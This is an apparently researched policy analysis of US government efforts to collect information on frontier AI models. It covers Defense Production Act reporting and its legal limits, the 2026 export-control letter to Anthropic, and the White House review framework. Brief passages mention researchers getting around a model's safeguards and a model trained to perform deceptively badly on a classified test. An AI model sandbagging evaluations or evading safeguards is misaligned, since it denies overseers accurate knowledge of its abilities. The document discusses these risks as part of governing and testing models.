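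BIS published the AI proposal less than three months after this decision. BIS could not have won a court challenge just by showing that its reading of "industry studies" or "national defense" was reasonable. A judge might have found it plausible that section 705 allowed a quarterly schedule but still concluded that the better reading allowed only separate surveys.

Loper Bright does not take away discretion that Congress has clearly granted. Section 705 gives the president the power to collect what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". A court would set the limits of this power and leave the president considerable room within them. It would probably not have second-guessed whether BIS needed a particular cybersecurity question, but it would have been more willing to decide whether questions about biased outputs were related to the Act.

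The other line of decisions applies the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to point to clear permission from Congress when it claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The Court used this doctrine in West Virginia v. EPA (2022) to reject a plan for cutting greenhouse gas emissions from power plants, and in 2023 to stop Biden from canceling student debt. Mehra argues that the AI reports could also raise a major question, because they might be expensive and because AI had become an important political issue. State legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024.

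The economic part of this argument is weak. In the student debt case, the estimated cost was $469 billion to $519 billion, about ten times the amount in an earlier case on evictions. Ward infers, while calling it an oversimplification, that a program costing around $50 billion might raise a major question. Even if BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year was ten times too low and each hour cost $500, the AI reports would have cost companies $25 million a year, one two-thousandth of $50 billion.

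Mehra adds that compliance could delay new products and put American companies at a disadvantage. But the proposed rule did not make companies wait for approval, so any delay would have come mainly from the time staff spent on the reports. The political part of the argument is better, since a permanent federal system for monitoring AI development would matter even if the reports took little work. But most of the Court's major questions cases were about the government forbidding or ordering something, or spending huge sums. Here the government wanted information, and Congress had expressly given it the power to require reports.

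Mehra also expected courts to be more lenient when the president acts on national security or foreign affairs. Such leniency now seems less certain. According to Rozenshtein, the Supreme Court used the major questions doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, even though tariffs affect foreign relations. A future president could not count on avoiding the doctrine by citing national security.

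Rozenshtein sees Biden's use of the Act as a partial precedent. That use makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all, but it does not make every other demand lawful. He was discussing a 2026 threat to use Title I against Anthropic, which would have gone much further than asking for information. No court approved the survey, so the precedent is more political than legal.

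### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies have this protection too, but they must still file tax returns, accident reports and many other forms. Courts are usually more tolerant of requirements to report plain facts than of requirements to express an opinion on a controversial subject.

BIS mostly asked for facts, such as the location of a cluster or the number of operations in a training run. The answers would also have been confidential, so companies would not have had to deliver a government message to their customers. A broad free speech challenge would therefore probably have failed.

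Confidentiality does not remove every problem, however. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state a confidential list of their major donors. The state collected the lists from thousands of charities but rarely used them, and the Court found that the rule burdened freedom of association more than necessary. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, one of the groups that won the case, later asked BIS to withdraw the AI proposal. AI developers do not have the same interest in keeping their supporters anonymous, but a court could still object if BIS demanded large amounts of information that its small staff never read.

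A more relevant ruling, X Corp. v. Bonta, came a week before BIS published its proposal. A federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech, disinformation and similar categories. The court thought this forced companies to take positions on contested issues. The AI reports were different because they were confidential and mostly technical. A question about whether a model's outputs were "discriminatory" would have been closer to what the California law required than a question about whether the model could find a software vulnerability.

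AI companies might also argue that training a model is a form of expression, because they choose what values the model should have. Rozenshtein considered this question unsettled in February 2026. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic decisions about which posts to show are protected speech, but several justices doubted how far the principle went. Rozenshtein was discussing an order to retrain a model, which would change what the company expresses. A duty to describe the training would be a much smaller intrusion, although it might discourage developers from making choices they expected officials to disapprove of.

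### Trade secrets

Details of how a company trains its best model can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Section 705 makes no exception for trade secrets, so a developer could not have refused to answer on that ground. It would have had to rely on the confidentiality rule in section 705(d) for protection.

The rule applies if the government considers the information confidential, as BIS does with all survey answers, or if the company asks for confidential treatment. A company could have made its own request in case a later administration changed BIS's practice. The exception is limited to national defense, but the government decides when it applies.

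The rule's limits on sharing inside the government are less clear. Section 705(d) forbids officials to publish or disclose confidential information but does not mention other agencies. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that expressly restricted the sharing of a price-control office's records with other agencies, but it removed the paragraph in 1992. BIS might have argued that it could pass a worrying test result to the Department of Energy's weapons experts, and a company might have argued that this was a disclosure. BIS could have settled the matter by listing the agencies that would receive the reports and binding them to the same rule.

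The Fifth Amendment adds some protection by requiring the government to pay for private property that it takes. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co. (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. A company that gave the government data under a promise of confidentiality could claim compensation if the government then disclosed the data. The promise in section 705(d) includes the national defense exception, so companies would have had fair warning of disclosures on that ground. If BIS had published a valuable training method for any other reason, the developer would have had a good claim to compensation.

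## Why did the reporting end, and could a president restart it?

The reporting ended because President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order before BIS had turned it into a regulation. He left in place the older law and rules that BIS had used to send its survey, so he or a later president could restart the reporting. But that would depend on the Act remaining in force, and Congress has lately extended it for only a few months at a time.

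### How the reporting ended

Comments on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024, 101 days before the change of president. BIS did not publish a final version in that time, and it does not appear to have explained why. On January 15, 2025, it did publish a much larger AI rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. But BIS can issue export rules without asking for comments first, while the Act required it to publish written responses to the comments on the reporting rule. After the November election, officials may also have seen little point in finishing a rule that the next administration was likely to drop.

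Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in that document, by his own count in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025). He gave no separate reason for ending the AI order. In the opening section of *Executive Order 14148*, he condemned the previous administration's "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and gave diversity programs and border policy as examples.

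Three days later Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which was specifically about AI. He wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and presented existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, quotes the order's goal as "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Section 5 (Federal Register, 2025) required senior White House advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, including regulations. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

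Neither order specifically criticized the Defense Production Act reports. The word "barrier" overstates their effect, since companies did not need permission to train or release anything and the paperwork was modest. The complaint about social agendas has slightly more basis, because BIS had defined red-teaming to include tests for "discriminatory outputs", but BIS could have deleted those words and kept the reports.

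The duty on cloud companies to report their foreign customers lost its legal basis at the same time. On March 17, 2025, Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House under the laws on national emergencies, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). He presumably reported it under those laws because the cloud provisions had relied on emergency powers.

### What became of the proposed rule and the answers?

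BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposed rule. In February 2026, a public tracker of Federal Register documents still listed it (RIN 0694-AJ55) as a proposal with no final version. There is no known withdrawal notice under that number.

This does not prove that BIS still considers the proposal open. Agencies also report the state of their rules in the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned regulations. Its "completed" category includes withdrawn rules as well as finished ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains. BIS could have withdrawn the proposal there with very little publicity.

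The difference is not very important, because a proposed rule binds nobody and BIS would have trouble finalizing this one even if it were still open. Its introduction relied on the 2023 order throughout, its thresholds reflected the models of 2024, and the comments on it are now more than two years old. A company could argue in court that the public never had a chance to comment on BIS's new reasons for the rule. Publishing a new proposal would be safer and would add only a few months.

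There is also no public record of what BIS did with the answers to the January 2024 survey. The confidentiality rule in section 705(d) does not depend on the 2023 order, so revoking the order did not free BIS to publish them. BIS probably still has the answers, because federal agencies generally need approval from the National Archives before they destroy records. The answers would describe models that companies have since replaced, but they could still give a future survey a baseline, for example on how companies protected their model weights in early 2024.

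### What did the revocation leave in place?

The revocation ended the president's instruction to the Secretary of Commerce, along with the definition of a dual-use foundation model and the interim thresholds. Companies only had to report what the Commerce Department asked for, so the reporting ended when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped asking.

The power to collect this information predates the 2023 order and comes from section 705 of the Defense Production Act and President Obama's 2012 delegation to the Commerce Department. Both survived Trump's revocation of that order, as did the survey regulations. BIS still uses them, most recently for its November 2026 survey of 3D printing.

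A Secretary of Commerce could therefore send AI developers another questionnaire without a new executive order, provided the Act is in force. The obstacle is mainly political, because the Secretary works for the president and a survey like the one from 2024 would be hard to reconcile with Trump's stated policy of removing barriers to AI development.

### Would a final rule have lasted longer?

Revoking an executive order does not automatically repeal the regulations that agencies have issued under it. If BIS had finalized its reporting rule, it would normally have had to propose a repeal, take comments and publish a final version to end the requirement. Until then, companies would, on paper, still have owed their quarterly notices.

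The AI Diffusion framework shows how slow this can be. Fourteen months after its publication, BIS had still not formally removed the provisions it wanted to rescind. BIS sent a final rule rescinding them to the White House for review on February 26, 2026. It then withdrew the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post of March 14.

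But those provisions had little effect by then, because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. BIS could have treated quarterly reporting the same way. Companies owed detailed answers only after BIS sent them questions, so the agency could have ignored the notices and sent no questions.

Congress could also have acted faster than BIS. The Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law, lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by simple majorities in both chambers if the president agrees. The next Congress can use it against rules that an outgoing administration finishes in its last months, and Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025. Once a rule is canceled this way, an agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Finishing the rule in December 2024 might therefore have made it harder for a future president to restart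 the reporting.

A rule completed by spring 2024 would have avoided this risk and might have produced several rounds of reports before the change of administration. But BIS took 317 days from the signing of the 2023 order just to propose a rule.

### Why the Act keeps expiring

Section 705 has an expiry date, like most of the Act. Congress has exempted four provisions from the sunset clause, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Section 705 is not one of them. The four provisions concern wage and price controls, protection from liability, voluntary agreements with industry, and foreign investment.

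For years this hardly mattered, because Congress renewed the Act for five or six years at a time. The last long renewal, passed in 2018, ran out on September 30, 2025. Since then the dates have been much closer together:

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2025 | Most of the Act lapsed | None |
| November 12, 2025 | Trump signed a government funding law that revived it | January 30, 2026 |
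| December 18, 2025 | Trump signed the annual defense authorization act | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2, 2026 | Trump signed another temporary funding law | December 11, 2026 |

The law that ended the lapse was mostly about appropriations, and its later parts extended other programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). The law of September 2026 had the same structure. Congress passed it by 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The clause on the Act, which replaces one date with another, takes up one sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), between provisions on food aid and on fees for testing toxic chemicals.

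The Act's renewal had become tied to budget disputes that had little to do with it, so the 2025 lapse does not show that Congress had turned against the Act. Such disputes can still leave a reporting system without a legal basis for weeks.

The next deadline is December 11, 2026, and by early December Congress had not extended the Act again. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that lawmakers expected another temporary funding law lasting until February or March. That law would extend the Act only if Congress included a separate clause for it, as it did in September.

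### What a lapse would do to quarterly reports

If the proposed rule had been in force in 2025, companies would have owed a notice on October 15, two weeks into the lapse. Could a company have ignored that requirement?

Officials could argue that surveys continue as normal during a short lapse, because a phrase in section 705 keeps it available for two years after the Act expires. But the sunset clause ends all of Title VII except the exempt provisions, which do not include section 705. A company could reply that the two-year phrase expired with the rest of the section.

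The company could also argue that the phrase makes more sense as a way to finish matters that began before the expiry, such as checking whether a supplier had overcharged on earlier orders. A demand for plans for new training runs is harder to justify on that reading. No court appears to have settled the question, so BIS would take a risk by relying on the two-year phrase to start a new inquiry.

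Most developers would probably have filed in October 2025 anyway, because they could expect Congress to revive the Act and some of them wanted government contracts. But a company with something to hide could have cited the lapse as a credible legal reason to delay its notice. A longer lapse would do more damage. The one from October 1990 to August 1991 was long enough to cover three quarterly deadlines. If Congress doesn't renew the Act by its December 2026 expiry date, the next reporting deadline on the old schedule would be January 15, 2027.

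### The DPA Modernization Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would end this series of short extensions by renewing the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031. Members of both parties introduced the bill on February 25, 2026, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on April 15. But as of August 13, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

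The bill would also rewrite section 705 and renumber it as section 305. The main changes that would affect AI reports are these:

| | Now | Under H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Information the president may demand | What is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" | What is "necessary" |
| Information for industry studies | Information "in order to perform" them | Information "essential" to perform them |
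| Maximum fine for refusing to answer | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Maximum fine for breaking confidentiality | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal information | No special rule in section 705 | The president may not use the section to obtain it |
| Court for challenges to actions under the Act | No single designated court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

Deleting the five words "or appropriate, in his discretion" could matter more than everything else in the table. Those words are the best textual reason for a court to let the government choose the questions. Without them, a judge could decide independently whether BIS needed each kind of information. Questions about planned training runs, large clusters and the security of model weights would still have a good chance of being upheld, because they closely resemble what BIS asks other industries. The broad category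 of other safety and reliability information would be less likely to be upheld. BIS might also have to explain why it needed quarterly reports when an annual survey would be less work for everyone.

The bill would also repeal section 723, the basis of the annual reports on offsets and a useful precedent for quarterly AI reports. Defenders of the AI reports could still cite that history, but they could no longer say that the Act itself provides for a recurring report of this kind.

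Some of the bill's changes would help the government. Adding public health emergency preparedness to the definition of national defense would strengthen the case for asking whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Sending all challenges to one appeals court could shorten a lawsuit, because a company could not start in a trial court of its choice and then appeal.

The bill also appears to apply the ordinary federal rules on public notice and comment to regulations under the Act, which currently has its own version. This would make little practical difference for AI reporting, since BIS already had to ask for comments.

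The ban on collecting sensitive personal information might affect questions about people, but it should not affect questions about operations, clusters or test results. BIS could presumably ask how many employees can access a model's weights and how the company screens those employees, but not request their background checks.

H.R. 7688 would create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, within the committee that coordinates the Act's use. The subcommittee would study how such technology could help national defense and fill gaps in supply chains. The bill would not itself require reports from AI developers.

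### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against an AI company far more forcefully than BIS ever had. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to an analysis Rozenshtein wrote before the deadline. The Pentagon had originally agreed to a contract that prohibited using Anthropic's model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

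The 2023 order used only the information power in Title VII, whereas Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. Agencies routinely use priority orders under Title I, including for software, and nobody disputed that such an order could make Anthropic serve the Pentagon before its other customers. But Title I also lets the government make a company accept a contract it does not want, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president sets. The government has used the allocation power very little since the Korean War, so its limits are largely untested.

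Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands that Hegseth might have made. The first is for the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, because the model's weights would not change. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The difference matters because the regulations under Title I normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government somewhat, but he quotes Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk".

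Hegseth might instead have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safeguards from the model itself. That looks much more like demanding a new product, though the government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a judge refused because Congress had not given the government that authority. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which does authorize some compulsion, but a court might still be unwilling to force a company to build something that conflicts with its own product.

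The 2023 order is only a partial precedent for either demand. The question about the reports was whether the information was relevant enough to national defense. BIS could have won every legal argument over its survey without settling the question in the argument over Claude, which is whether the government can make a company supply something it has chosen not to sell.

Republicans had criticized the reporting requirements as overreach, and a Republican administration then threatened a much more coercive use of the same law. A future president who wants to restart the reports could cite that threat as evidence that both parties consider AI important to national defense under the Act. The threat would not bind courts, but it would make the reports harder to oppose on political grounds.

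It might also make companies more reluctant to report. Title I lets the president impose a contract on anyone he finds capable of performing it, and quarterly reports on clusters, new models and who holds the weights would help officials judge which companies are capable. The confidentiality rule stops the government from publishing this information, but section 705 expressly allows the government to collect information for administering the Act, which includes Title I. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon would have reason to worry that the government might use its answers against it. A new order could reduce this concern by forbidding agencies to use the reports to prepare Title I demands.

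H.R. 7688 might also limit such threats. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the president invoke Title I only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. But the bill places this condition in a subsection about controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The government could argue that an order to one company falls outside that subsection and so does not need an emergency.

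### What a new reporting order would need

A president who wanted the reports back would need to take roughly these steps:

1. **Make sure that the Act is in force.** After December 11, 2026, this depends on another extension. The two-year phrase in section 705 is a poor foundation for a new program.
2. **Give the Commerce Department a clear instruction.** The 2012 delegation may be enough for a survey, but a new order could state expressly that BIS may issue subpoenas to AI developers, which the 2012 order leaves unclear. It should also replace the parts of Trump's 2025 AI policy that point the other way.
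3. **Define the purpose and check what the government already knows.** Section 705 requires both. The check would take more work than in 2024, because agencies have since set up other channels, including one under a June 2026 order on models with advanced cyber abilities.
4. **Decide who has to report.** The old threshold of 10^26 operations is out of date, so the order would need a lower number, a second trigger based on test results, or both.
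5. **Send a survey first.** BIS needed 88 days in 2023 and 2024. It now has a questionnaire to revise and presumably the earlier answers to learn from, so it could be quicker.
6. **Write a regulation for the quarterly reports.** This would take a new proposal, another round of comments and a final rule.

The survey and the regulation could proceed at the same time, and the survey would be useful even if the regulation failed. BIS would also need more staff and secure storage for the answers. It could borrow specialists from agencies that already test AI models, although the order would have to specify whether they may see confidential reports.

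A president would need to start the regulation early. The 2023 order was revoked 448 days after it was signed, and BIS took 317 of those days to propose a rule. At the same pace, a president who signed a new order on the first day of a term would see a proposal in early December. If BIS then needed six months to answer the comments, the final rule would appear the following June, leaving about two and a half years of reports before the term ended.

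## What has the executive branch used in place of the reports?

The Trump administration has not revived the reports, but since June 2026 officials have examined some of the most advanced AI models before the public could use them. They have relied on a voluntary order, an export-control letter to Anthropic, a request to OpenAI and a review framework that the White House has kept private. None of these uses the Defense Production Act, although the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in February.

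The administration's approach changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the June order to that announcement.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Much of it aims to protect government and private computer systems from AI-assisted attacks. Section 3 deals with new models and gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

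One replacement was a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies share the results with developers only "as appropriate".

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which may come before the public release. It can also help officials choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no minimum period of government access. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

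The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share responsibility for this work. The Commerce Department, which ran the 2024 survey, only advises through NIST. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial products. The NSA knows far more about hacking than BIS does, so it is well placed to design the test. But a developer that disagrees with the result may not be able to find out what the test measured.

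Trump cited no particular statute, only his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". He didn't need one, because a president can direct agencies and ask companies for help without new powers. But without such a statute, section 3 contains no subpoenas or penalties. It also lacks the confidentiality rule in section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, so developers must rely on the framework's nondisclosure terms and general trade secret law.

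Under its final clause, nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only section 3. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agreements did not include every leading developer. The Congressional Research Service warns that the new framework could also have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

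### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it exported or transferred either model. The requirement also applied to giving access to any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026).

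Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he did not explain the risk in detail.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it. It argued that other public models could do what the researchers had shown, and that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process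 set by statute.

The restriction on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown mainly because of how Anthropic identified its users. A company that had verified its customers' nationality could perhaps have kept serving Americans. If developers start verifying nationality, a similar letter will have less effect inside the United States.

### Was the letter lawful?

The Commerce Department uses "is-informed" letters to tell a company privately that it needs an export license for a particular item or customer. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department uses them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually name specific customers, and a broader public rule often follows. Just Security considers the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

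*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes Lutnick's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

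The regulation does not match the letter well, because it concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter applied equally to, for instance, a Canadian accountant using Fable 5 for spreadsheets.

A bigger problem is that access to a model may not be an export at all. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

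The government could answer that access can give away the technology indirectly, through distillation, in which a rival developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that engineers can sometimes work out ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the export rules do not treat showing that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation therefore seems a weak basis for treating every conversation with a model as an export. The essay also raises an exemption for widely distributed software, which Anthropic might have claimed for Fable 5.

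No court appears to have decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the letter. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### How the controls ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the controls on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

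By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. It had also made several promises, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists:

- designated agencies will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them;
- Anthropic will quickly notify the government of serious ways around its safeguards and of patterns of misuse;
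- officials will see its reports on threats before publication;
- Anthropic will provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Some of this overlaps with the red-teaming information that BIS proposed in 2024 to collect from every large developer through a public rule. In 2026 the government instead obtained promises from one developer, Anthropic, while negotiating over a product it had effectively taken off the market. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to such cooperation.

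Members of Congress questioned the procedure. In a June 18 letter, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) called the action a significant new use of export powers that mattered for the whole AI industry. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies, according to S&P Global (2026).

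### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the same day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but did not release them to the public. It had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of partners and told officials who they were.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, and it took place on July 9, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. The request had delayed the public launch by 13 days.

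The government does not appear to have issued a formal order, and the voluntary framework was not yet finished. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. Axios reported that the company considered such reviews unsustainable. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, criticized the government for not hiring the experts it needed. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

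### The framework of August 2026

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework, so many observers expected to read the framework. An official told Axios in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

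Officials briefed companies on August 4. Those present included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Coleman, and Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Most of what the public knows comes from people who described the meetings to reporters. Their account, in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), includes these points:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
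- Open models, which anyone can download, are outside the framework.
- During the review of up to 30 days, there are limits on employees' access to the model, high-security storage, and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- Companies should share models that are as close to release as possible, not early versions.

The exclusion of open models is hard to explain on security grounds. An early review would be more useful for an open model, because a company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot recall an open one that thousands of people have already downloaded. The administration may have wanted to avoid discouraging open releases, or it may have reasoned that the most capable American models were closed anyway.

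The order lets developers ask about models "under development", but the preference for nearly finished models also narrows its scope. This preference probably makes the tests more accurate, since an early version can differ greatly from the final one. But officials learn less about what happens inside a company before a product is ready.

The White House still had not published the framework by October 13. Conner (2026) wrote that day in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

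### The September commitments and Clayton's task force

On September 29 Trump met technology executives at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary four-point plan that emphasizes internal controls and independent audits. The headline of Duball's article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the plan's legal status. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

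These promises resemble the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Outsiders could learn more from independent audits than from a company's own statement, but only if the auditors can see enough and someone other than the company reads the results. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the plan a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

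Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It had adopted a charter by October 15, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

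The task force started with a 120-day time limit, which would expire around mid-February 2027. It also told AI companies to report incidents in which their systems misbehave, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This is the closest the administration has come to asking for regular information about what happens inside AI companies. However, no known law or regulation requires companies to send the task force these reports, and the warning does not specify a penalty.

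### A flexible partnership or licensing without a law?

The White House calls its approach common-sense collaboration with industry, and there is a reasonable case for it. AI companies release new models every few months, while BIS took 317 days to propose its reporting rule. In June the government and Anthropic took 18 days to agree on new safeguards and restore the models. Officials can also update a classified test as models improve without writing a new regulation. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to perform deceptively badly on it.

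The companies also have some reasons to like the voluntary arrangement. Early contact with officials can prevent a surprise after launch, and Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks on the approach behind the June order. Anthropic praised the cooperation but did not think it should stay voluntary. It wrote that the rules should be "codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers.

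The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that several government actions have together created a de facto licensing system. Commerce effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI then delayed a launch on request, and the administration announced when OpenAI could go ahead. Other developers could see what might happen if they refused such a request.

The think tank also calls the June 12 letter a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to create mandatory licensing. That goes too far legally, because the promise covers only section 3 and Lutnick relied on export law. The practical objection is much stronger. In July, Kessler, who heads BIS, tied the voluntary process to a mandatory power by telling Congress that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the path in the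 June order.

"Licensing" therefore fairly describes what Anthropic and OpenAI experienced in June and July, but it less clearly describes the system since August. The framework leaves out open models and probably many less advanced developers. No company is known to have declined a review and released a covered model anyway. Such a case would show how voluntary the framework is.

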